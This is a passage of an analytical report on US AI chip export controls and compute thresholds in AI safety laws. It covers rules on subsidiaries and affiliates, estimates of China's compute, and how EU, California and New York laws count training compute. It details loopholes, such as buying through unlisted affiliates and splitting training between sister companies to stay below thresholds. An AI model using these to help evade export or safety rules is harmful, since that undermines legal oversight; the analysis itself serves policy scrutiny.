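The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release that uses the administration's new name for AI, says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work. Agencies rarely say that others wrote their regulations. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said that Commerce, BIS's parent department, was completing it. Both accounts could be true if Commerce finished a text that others had drafted.

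Treasury and Commerce were quarrelling at the time. The Associated Press reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied in a joint statement that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

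The drafting dispute probably has little effect on the rule's validity, since BIS issued it under its own powers. It may matter more when BIS has to decide what counts as a linked data centre and whose computing power to add together, since BIS will be interpreting a text that it attributes to other people.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

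Suppliers that refuse any operator with Chinese tenants are stricter than the BIS rule, which allows four racks. To use that allowance, a seller would have to find out how an operator's sites are connected, who owns its customers and what those customers run, and BIS might still interpret "aggregate" differently. Four racks cost roughly $12 million at the price Indosat paid, a small sale relative to the risk of an export violation.

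## Buying through subsidiaries and unlisted affiliates

A Chinese company that wants to own restricted chips can have another company in its group buy them. If a licence is required because of where the chips are going, a subsidiary in Singapore can place the order. An unlisted affiliate can place it if the requirement applies only to buyers named on a blacklist.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written rules against buying through subsidiaries and through unlisted affiliates. Its headquarters test treats a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary as Chinese, but after a year of confusion, officials disagreed about whether the test had been in force. Its 50 percent rule extends the blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms own, but the agency suspended that rule six weeks after issuing it.

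### The headquarters test

The first US chip controls, in October 2022, applied to exports to China. Alibaba could not import an A100 to Hangzhou, but its subsidiary in Singapore could buy one. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this on 17 November 2023 by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that was headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the buyer was located. BIS used headquarters rather than place of incorporation, which matters because Alibaba and many other large Chinese technology companies have a top holding company registered in the Cayman Islands.

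The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied the same idea worldwide. It required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, and sorted countries into three tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that companies from 18 close allies could buy fairly freely, companies from China and the other D:5 countries faced a presumption of denial, and most other countries had a national quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end chips. A buyer's tier depended on its parent as well as its location. The German subsidiary of a Chinese company counted as Chinese, and the German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the exemption for German firms.

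The new worldwide requirement in section 742.6 of the export regulations covered Chinese-owned buyers abroad, so BIS no longer needed a separate rule for them. It moved the most powerful chips from the 2023 provision, section 744.23, to the worldwide requirement. Chips in the lower control tier stayed under section 744.23.

The move also increased sellers' legal risk. Under section 744.23, a seller needed a licence only if it had "knowledge" that the buyer was Chinese-owned. Hogan Lovells notes in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that section 742.6 has no such condition, so a seller can break the rule without knowing who owns its customer.

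In May 2025, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would rescind it later. The press release did not mention the headquarters test, which for the most powerful chips then existed only in text that the rule had added. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, written soon afterwards, told clients that earlier chip controls were unchanged. The rule had technically replaced one of those controls, though the assumption was a natural one. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026.

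"The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous paper that began circulating in Washington on 29 May 2026, argued that Chinese companies could now buy the best American chips in most countries outside China. On 31 May, BIS published guidance saying that the headquarters test still applied. BIS reasoned that the test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the agency's promise not to enforce that rule had never covered sales to Chinese-owned companies.

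### Whether Chinese companies bought chips through the gap

Any gap was narrower than the paper suggested. Nvidia could not have used it, because the Commerce Department had separately sent the company a letter requiring licences for such sales, and AMD was under similar restrictions. Any gap would have helped the companies that build Nvidia's and AMD's chips into servers and resell them, which is how most of this hardware reaches customers.

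There is little evidence that anyone did so. Freifeld and Potkin, reporting for Reuters on the day of the guidance, quoted one chip industry source who estimated that exports had reached hundreds of thousands of chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had bought them "very likely at scale". Neither identified a buyer or a shipment. At the roughly $43,000 per chip that Indosat paid in Jakarta, 200,000 chips would have cost $8.6 billion. Hawkins reported in Bloomberg's *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place. In the same report, an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the gap as a "social media story" and said that the company's partners had always acted as though it did not exist.

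Chinese companies' behaviour also suggests that they did not feel free to buy. Some sellers kept applying for licences to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. Datasection's unnamed customer, reportedly Tencent, was arranging to rent chips in Japan and Australia in late 2025, although a local subsidiary could have bought them outright if the anonymous paper is right. Renting has other advantages, so this is only weak evidence against large purchases, but the evidence for them is about as weak.

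Some officials believed that the decisions of May 2025 had made the sales legal until BIS published its guidance. But a BIS official told Hawkins that the gap had never existed and that anyone who had shipped chips to Chinese-owned companies without a licence had violated export controls. According to the anonymous paper, BIS told a company in writing in spring 2026 that it did not need a licence. The official said this was false. When Hawkins asked about any other written confirmation, the official replied that the agency was reviewing its records.

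Suppose a Taiwanese server maker sold Blackwell machines to Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary in January 2026 without a licence. People who agree on every fact about the sale could still disagree about whether it was legal. On one view, it was legal avoidance because the seller used an opening that the government had left. On BIS's view, the sale broke the rule even if the seller believed its customer was Malaysian-owned.

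BIS has the better textual argument. An agency does not repeal a regulation by announcing that it will not enforce it, so section 742.6 remained in force. A decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also supports BIS. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that the GAO classed the press release as a "rule", which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress.

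But this argument also covers sales that BIS did not want to stop. The same paragraph of section 742.6 contained the worldwide licence requirement, so a large unlicensed sale to an Indian company in India was also a violation on paper, even though BIS had told sellers to disregard that requirement. Sellers had to work out which part of the paragraph BIS still meant to enforce. It would therefore be awkward for BIS to punish sales made before its guidance, except perhaps where a seller had hidden the buyer's ownership. Breaking a written rule after the regulator has apparently promised not to enforce it does not fit well under either avoidance or evasion.

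BIS did little to settle the question for past sales. It allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, but did not define the term. It also referred companies to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure. A seller that uses it can hope for leniency, but must admit to a violation for a sale that some officials considered legal.

The same press release may have weakened the controls on foundries. The foundry rule makes companies such as TSMC presume that an advanced chip is a restricted processor. That presumption has little effect if the customer is a front company in a country where even a restricted processor needs no licence. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that BIS had arguably nullified the foundry rule by not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS denied this, but the Senate Banking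 Committee's *Letter to Kessler re ECRA Loopholes* (2026) still described the gap as open in July, four months before the November 2026 changes to the foundry rule.

### The Entity List and the 50 percent rule

BIS adds organisations to the Entity List by name when it considers them a threat to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send many of these organisations almost anything under US export jurisdiction, including chips too weak to fall under the headquarters test. But a subsidiary is legally a separate company, so listing a parent did not automatically cover it. BIS had to find and list each affiliate, and the parent could register a new one in days.

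On 29 September 2025, BIS announced a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. The rule adds together the stakes of different listed owners, as the Treasury Department does for financial sanctions. In the following example, a Malaysian company wants to buy American servers. Listed companies A and B own the shares shown, and unlisted Malaysian investors own the rest.

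| Listed owners' shares | Covered by the Entity List alone | Covered by the 50 percent rule |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 50% | No | Yes |
| A owns 49% | No | No |
| A owns 30%, B owns 30% | No | Yes, at 60% together |

Company A could escape the rule by selling 1 percent of the shares. It might still control the Malaysian company if the other shares are spread among many owners, or if its own shares carry extra votes. In the last case, A and B would have to sell more than 10 percent between them.

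The headquarters test doesn't use a percentage. If A is Chinese and owns half of the company, a seller of advanced chips has to decide whether A is the company's ultimate parent. If A and B are both Chinese and own 30 percent each, Chinese companies own most of the business, but it may have no single parent. It isn't obvious from the wording whether the test covers that case, so the 50 percent rule is clearer there.

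Within two weeks, on 9 October 2025, China announced sweeping limits on rare-earth exports, which Tan's Carnegie analysis describes as a response to the 50 percent rule. The limits included a similar 50 percent test, under which China would in principle refuse licences to majority-owned subsidiaries of foreign companies on its control lists. Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of the month and agreed, among other terms, that the United States would suspend its rule, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its rare-earth limits.

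That year has now run out, but the rule is still not in force. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension by two months, until 10 January 2027, without giving a reason. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by the same length of time on the day the first US suspension expired, and attributed the decision to the latest round of trade talks. China had imposed those controls in April 2025, so they were not a reply to the 50 percent rule, but the matching dates suggest that the rule's return depends on the negotiations.

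Soon after the suspension began, a group of senators urged the administration to reinstate the rule. Their *Letter to Trump Administration re Suspension of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025), published by Senator Wyden's office, describes how blocked firms had used networks of shell companies and unlisted subsidiaries to obtain AI chips. The senators also warned that the suspension gave affiliates of blacklisted companies a year to restructure. With the extension, those affiliates will have had 14 months, during which they have known the ownership threshold and the date on which the rule might return. An owner with 51 percent has had ample time to sell 2 percent and fall below the threshold.

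### Inspur and its Californian affiliate

BIS added Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, to the Entity List in March 2023. By August that year, Inspur's wholly owned American distributor, Inspur Systems, was listed as Aivres Systems in the company's interim report, and the annual report published in April 2024 no longer mentioned it, according to Asia Times. Aivres kept the same offices and staff, according to a New York Times investigation recounted in Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*.

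Aivres supplied the racks INF Tech rented in Jakarta, but that deal was a small part of Aivres's business. The Times traced at least $5.6 billion of its exports to Southeast Asia over the 23 months to February 2026. Computers with Blackwell chips made up more than $3 billion of that. At the Jakarta price, $3 billion would buy about 70,000 chips. ByteDance and Alibaba were among the companies that ultimately used the servers.

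In March 2025, BIS added 80 organisations to the Entity List, including six Inspur subsidiaries but not Aivres. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* nevertheless presented the additions as the end of the subsidiary problem.

The 50 percent rule would not have covered Aivres either. Inspur owned about a third of the company, according to the Wall Street Journal, and the rule applies only to foreign companies, so it would not cover an American company even if Inspur owned every share. BIS describes the law behind the Entity List as providing for a list of "foreign persons", so it is doubtful that the agency could add a Californian company by name.

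Another reason the headquarters test had no effect is that it applies to destinations outside the United States, and Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place in California. Aivres then exported the servers to Indosat, an Indonesian buyer, so every step could be legal even if Aivres's ultimate parent was in China. BIS's November 2026 rule changes this by requiring a licence for the export to Indonesia.

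US law forbids any company to buy restricted American technology on behalf of a blacklisted one. Aivres's purchases were therefore lawful if it was an independent business in which Inspur held shares, but violations if it was buying for Inspur, whatever the size of Inspur's stake. Aivres kept the same offices and staff, and the Times found that it went on serving its Chinese parent's global business. This evidence suggests that Aivres was buying for Inspur but does not prove it. Federal officials have begun looking into the company, though it is unclear how far they have got.

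It is unclear who owns Aivres now. Some Chinese commentators say that China Greatwall Technology Group, a state-owned company that is not on the Entity List, fully controls it, but they cite no official announcement.

### What sellers have to find out

A seller can look up a customer's address and check its name against a list in minutes, but finding its ultimate parent can mean tracing shareholdings through several countries, some of which do not publish them. CM Trade Law advises exporters of advanced chips to check which people or companies ultimately own each of their customers. For the H200, BIS (2026) also requires the applicant to list remote users whose ultimate parent is in China, Russia or one of six other places, so a seller may have to investigate its customer's customers.

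Even C4ADS could not say for certain whether Megaspeed's owners have ties to China. A server maker with an order to fill would need a firmer answer, and section 742.6 would not excuse an honest mistake.

Mistakes are expensive for foreign sellers as well as American ones. In June 2026, the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over shipments to Huawei and its affiliates, in a settlement announced by BIS (2026). The goods were sensors and car software worth about $72 million, mostly made outside the United States. Those affiliates were on the Entity List by name, and unlisted affiliates are harder for a seller to identify.

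Companies had complained about the burden of the chip rules before BIS added the headquarters test. In comments on the 2022 controls, one warned that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them, and that smaller firms would either break them unknowingly or refuse legitimate sales to be safe. Another counted tens of millions of affected items, each needing analysis or marking. BIS rejected the first complaint but simplified some of the provisions. Ownership checks add to this work and make refusing a sale more attractive. Selling to a Malaysian company with a Chinese minority shareholder may be legal, but a supplier can avoid having to check by selling to someone else.

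Foreign governments objected most to the AI Diffusion Rule, which treated almost every buyer according to its nationality. When the Commerce Department abandoned the rule, one reason it gave was the harm to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, which sells ownership-screening services. Critics also feared that buyers in those countries would turn to other suppliers. The headquarters test avoids much of this friction because it singles out companies from arms-embargoed countries. But a sale between two companies in Malaysia still requires Washington's permission if one of them has a Chinese parent, and Malaysia may have worked to attract that company.

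## How much computing power the hardware workarounds have supplied

By early 2026, chips just under the export limits, rented chips and Chinese-designed processors had given Chinese companies computing power equal to roughly 2.3 million H100s. Smuggling had added the equivalent of perhaps half a million more. These estimates have wide margins of error because cloud companies do not disclose what they rent to Chinese customers, and nobody can count smuggled chips directly.

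### Converting every chip to H100s

An H100 equivalent (H100e) is the amount of arithmetic that one H100 can do. To convert another chip, analysts divide its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is about 1,980 trillion operations a second. The H20 performs 296 trillion, so it counts as 0.15 H100e. An H200 counts as 1, Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76, and Nvidia's B200 and B300 as about 2.5.

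The fullest count by route is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an early 2026 estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk. It has no figure for licensed H200s, which had barely begun to arrive by then. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026 would amount to 60,000 to 96,000 chips. The smuggling figure is included only for comparison and comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

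| Route | H100e | 90% confidence range | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-limit chips bought | 400,000 | 395,000–570,000, including 63,000 H100e bought before the controls | to early 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Licensed H200s delivered | 60,000–96,000 | none published | quarter to 25 October 2026 | Calculated from Nvidia's sales |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | to early 2026 | ChinaTalk |
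| Chips bought by foreign subsidiaries | no separate estimate | none published | – | Partly included in rentals |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | to early 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| *Smuggled chips, for comparison* | 660,000 | 290,000–1,600,000 | to end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

The figure for near-limit chips is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. It covers the A800, H800, H20 and AMD's MI308X, but not the L20 and L2, which sold in small numbers. However, arithmetic speed is a poor measure of the H20. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed but about 1.8 million by memory bandwidth, because each H20 reads memory faster than an H100.

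ChinaTalk also seems to overvalue the MI308X by counting it as two-thirds of an H100. That would give the chip a TPP of over 10,000, more than twice the level that would have required a licence. AMD sold only 32,500 of them to China, so any error hardly changes the total.

Much larger numbers have been reported for the H200. The House Select Committee on China cited reports that more than 400,000 could reach China's leading AI companies, but those were approved or expected purchases, not deliveries.

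Rentals supply the most computing power of the hardware workarounds, but their total is also the least certain. ChinaTalk's post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible range at 670,000 to 9 million H100e. It is based on a simulation that repeatedly picked a size for each project from a plausible range, then scaled up the result to account for undiscovered rentals. The upper bound is closer to the most that cloud companies could supply than to an estimate of what they do supply. The INF Tech, Datasection and Aolani deals come to only about 133,000 H100e, even if every chip ordered is running. Much of the remaining uncertainty concerns a cluster that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle in Johor.

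ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this capacity for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centres. This reason is weak, because most of the traffic in a training run is between chips at the same site, and the engineers who flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives avoided the long-distance connection. A more serious limit is that the million H100e are spread over many sites and owners.

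Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much computing power subsidiaries have supplied. An unconfirmed estimate puts it at hundreds of thousands of chips. If that meant 200,000 Blackwells, they would supply 500,000 H100e. Some of these chips may already be in the rental figure, which includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, so adding the two figures could count those chips twice.

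Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic total. By the end of March 2026, it had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 of the older 910Bs, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Those sales would raise the domestic total to about 1.1 million H100e. That total overstates how much of the computing power is domestic or lawful, because many of the 910Cs contain memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, and silicon that Huawei obtained from TSMC by deceit.

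The smuggling estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100e went missing or were diverted. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion but allowed for 10 to 80 percent, which is a major reason its estimate has such a wide range. At the upper end, smuggled chips would have made up most of the AI computing power inside China at the end of 2025. C4ADS found far less diversion in other public records: 56 restricted chips in six months of Chinese procurement records and $13.4 million of diverted shipments in trade data. It warned that these figures almost certainly understate the true volume.

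### China's share of the world's computing power

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to 2.8 million H100e, including smuggled chips and chips bought before the 2022 controls. Its range is 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is about 14 percent of the 20 million it gives as the world total.

In a companion article of the same title, ChinaTalk reached 2.8 million H100e again by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the result depends heavily on one assumption. ChinaTalk found that the work needed at least 558,000 H100e, then divided by 20 percent, the assumed share of China's chips in use at any moment. Using 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and 30 percent would give 1.9 million. The 20 percent figure also seems implausibly low for a country short of chips, even allowing for those in transit or in unfinished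 data centres.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a lower share, estimating from customs records in October 2026 that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. The two estimates are compatible because Epoch counts chips by location. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world's.

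These shares go out of date quickly. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026 and Huawei to produce 880,000. Nvidia's output alone would exceed ChinaTalk's figure for the entire world. To match 14 percent of it, Chinese companies would have to add about 3.2 million H100e in the year, nearly four times Huawei's expected output.

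Totals also don't show how the chips are distributed, which matters for the largest training runs. Cottier and Bye estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has a capacity of 81,000 H100e, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out from Huawei's sales which chips Huawei had probably installed.

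Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100e, more than half of what ChinaTalk counted in all of China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. The 36,000 B200s in ByteDance's Malaysian deal would come to 90,000 H100e, so this one rental may have given ByteDance more computing power than Huawei currently has at Horinger.

### How far behind Chinese models are

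The gap between China and the United States is much smaller in AI models than in hardware. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as level with the G7 and its partners in AI models, but rates the G7 group as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models. He calculated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Epoch published its estimate seven weeks before Raschka's and used different tests, so the two figures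 do not establish that Chinese models are especially weak at hacking. Comparisons of public models also leave out those that companies keep for internal use.

*America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, estimates that American laboratories' models are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and that the American laboratories have about seven times as much computing power. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a sevenfold lead equals a little over two years of growth. The lead in models is much shorter, so the number of chips cannot fully explain it.

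### Why the gap does not show whether the controls work

Chinese developers have become more efficient, partly because they had to. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes them adapting to the shortage by processing more requests together and running different stages of answering on different chips. DeepSeek rewrote its communication software to cope with the H800's slow links. The controls may have encouraged methods that later made the controls less effective. But American developers can copy any method their Chinese rivals publish and run it on more chips.

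Distillation also shortens the lag. Anthropic says Chinese companies are rapidly closing the gap by training on the outputs of American models without permission (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. If the explanation is right, a three-month lag partly reflects how fast Chinese laboratories can learn from American models, and would be a poor measure of what they could build alone.

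Stockpiles delay the effect of export controls. About a third of the 1.5 million processors that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during the year. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. A model released in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how restrictive the memory controls will be in 2027.

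Part of the hardware gap would exist without export controls. Kyle Chan told the House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories lack computing power because of both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Beijing has also contributed to the gap by restricting imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them again and by delaying the H200.

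Nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have bought without the export controls, but their H20 purchases allow a rough estimate of the controls' effect. The companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s, according to Epoch AI. At an assumed $30,000 each, the same money would have bought about 600,000 H100s. The H20s provided less than 40 percent of the arithmetic capacity those H100s would have, but about three times the memory bandwidth. The controls therefore made training much more expensive but may have made running models cheaper.

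### Whether the workarounds emptied the rules

ChinaTalk argues that rentals made export controls on the most advanced chips practically powerless. Its estimate that rentals supplied more computing power than all Chinese chipmakers combined gives this view some support. The House Select Committee on China goes further, concluding that China could not have a competitive AI industry without Western supply, which it says includes chipmaking equipment, memory, rented chips and capabilities copied from American models. Anthropic also describes a scenario for 2028 in which China catches up by using American computing power.

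*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) argues that export controls have substantially slowed China despite poor implementation. It explains the strong Chinese models by arguing that the controls affect a single training run less than a whole ecosystem. A laboratory can usually gather enough chips for one good model, but it is much harder to find enough for many laboratories to run experiments and serve hundreds of millions of users at the same time.

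There are signs of such a shortage. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China. Huawei did open one cluster for foreign customers two months later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If that is correct, refusing to sell China those chips denies it a large amount of computing power.

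RAND's account fits the evidence better. DeepSeek needed only 2,048 H800s to train V3, and no rule so far has stopped a determined company from getting that many chips. Yet China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power within its borders. The workarounds did more to undermine the aim of keeping individual Chinese laboratories from building strong models than the aim of limiting how much AI China can develop and use overall. Even so, Chinese companies would have had about a third less computing power without rentals.

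The November 2026 rule on remote access may provide a better test. If BIS refuses most of the licences that existing data centres need by 17 February 2027, Chinese companies could lose much of their largest source of computing power within months. If Chinese models then fall further behind over the following year, that would suggest that rented chips had been keeping the lag shorter. The result will still be hard to interpret, because Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed chips to China and Huawei's supply of foreign memory is running out at about the same time.

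## Keeping a model below a training-compute threshold

However many chips it has, a developer can avoid most AI safety duties if it trains its model with few enough operations. The limit is 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. How hard it is to stay within the limit depends on what each law counts. Besides the main training run, a modern model may learn from text that other models generated for it, go through several rounds of later training, and benefit from its developer's experiments. Leaving any of these out of the count lowers the total for the same model.

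There is no documented case of a developer sizing a model to stay below a threshold. The rules do make this possible, mainly when two companies share the training, when a model learns from a larger one, or when the computing takes place after training.

### What the European Union counts

The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute. The Act's recitals include pre-training (the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. As a general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement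 on them.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| All training that adjusts the model's parameters | Training of a larger "parent" model used in distillation |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of existing parameters that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training of auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers in reinforcement learning |
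| | Safety tests and other diagnostics |
| | Experiments that only taught the developer's staff something |

A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. The Commission makes an exception for public data because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from everything else on the internet. That reason applies to a company that finds the data online, but a company that generated the data itself could apparently also exclude that compute by publishing the data, although its rivals could then train on it.

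Every operation counts equally, whatever number format the chip uses, so a developer gains nothing by switching to shorter numbers.

Providers can estimate the total in two ways. From the hardware, they multiply the cluster's useful throughput by the length of the run in seconds. From the model's design, they can use an approximation for large dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

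Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For DeepSeek's V3, only the 37 billion parameters active for each token belong in the formula. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The hardware method, with 2.79 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation, gives about 4 × 10^24. By either method, V3 competed with the best American models while using less than half the compute set by the European threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold.

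The Commission accepts compute estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent. An honest estimate just below 10^25 could therefore describe a run of almost 1.3 × 10^25. A provider that deliberately chose the low end of the range would not be using its best judgement, and this would be evasion rather than avoidance. Providers must also record their assumptions, so officials could check whether those assumptions consistently lower the estimate.

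A provider must estimate its training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it must keep track of compute for as long as the model is in use, because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. A company therefore cannot restart the count by continuing to train a released model under a new name.

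The rules are more lenient for a company that modifies another company's model. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a change significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a proportion because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data.

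If the second company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold replaces the one-third test. The threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations if the original model already counts as posing systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the heavier duties for its own version. The Commission acknowledged in the guidelines that few modifications at the time were large enough to qualify.

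### What California and New York count

California's definition is much shorter. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer. The statute does not mention synthetic data or explain how to estimate the total.

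A company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. A start-up that takes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own therefore seems to have no duties under SB 53. The law firm Cooley is more cautious. Its *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the New York law, which uses the same definition, applies to them.

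The $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. Investment does not count as revenue, so a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sold little has only the lighter duties.

SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Suppose one subsidiary of a large company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company then trains it with another 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither subsidiary has used 10^26 itself. On a literal reading, neither is a frontier developer, so the revenue test, which covers only frontier developers, doesn't apply to them. A court might well treat the parent as having trained the model through its subsidiaries, though the court would have little guidance because the statute's definitions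 don't include "person".

New York is better protected against this. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definitions almost word for word, but it defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Two sister companies carrying out a shared training plan would therefore probably count as one developer.

New York dropped a different safeguard. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, explains that the version of the RAISE Act Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Cooley confirms that the amendment removed this clause, along with a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute, to bring the act closer to California's law.

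### Four ways to save training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques a developer could use to get a more capable model without crossing a threshold. They wrote at the end of 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was still in force, and took their figures from earlier experiments, many on models tiny by today's standards. The estimates are therefore dated, and some of the gaps have since closed.

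| Technique | Estimated effect | Their proposal | EU and California now, for a single developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 14.4% more compute gives a detectable gain | Count it above 15% of original compute | Both count all of it |
| Reusing a model, including by distillation | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover the new model if the old one is covered, or lower the threshold tenfold | Neither counts the larger model's training |
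| Model expansion | 20–76% less compute | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth | Both count the old and new training |
| Extra inference compute | 100 to 1,000 times more per answer replaces about 100 times more training | Add the equivalent training compute | Neither counts it |

### Fine-tuning

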